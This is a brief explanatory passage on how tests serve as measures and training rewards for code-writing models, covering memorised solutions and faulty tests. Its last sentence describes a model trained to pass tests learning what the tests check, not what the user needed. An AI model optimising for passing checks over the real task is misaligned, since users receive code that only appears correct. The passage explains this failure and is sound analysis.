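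Bad tests make a model look less capable than it is, while remembered solutions make it look more capable. A bad test does more harm if developers use it as a reward, because training then makes the model less likely to write correct programs. Tests are a much better guide than resemblance to existing code, but a model trained to pass them learns what the tests check, which may differ from what the user needed.
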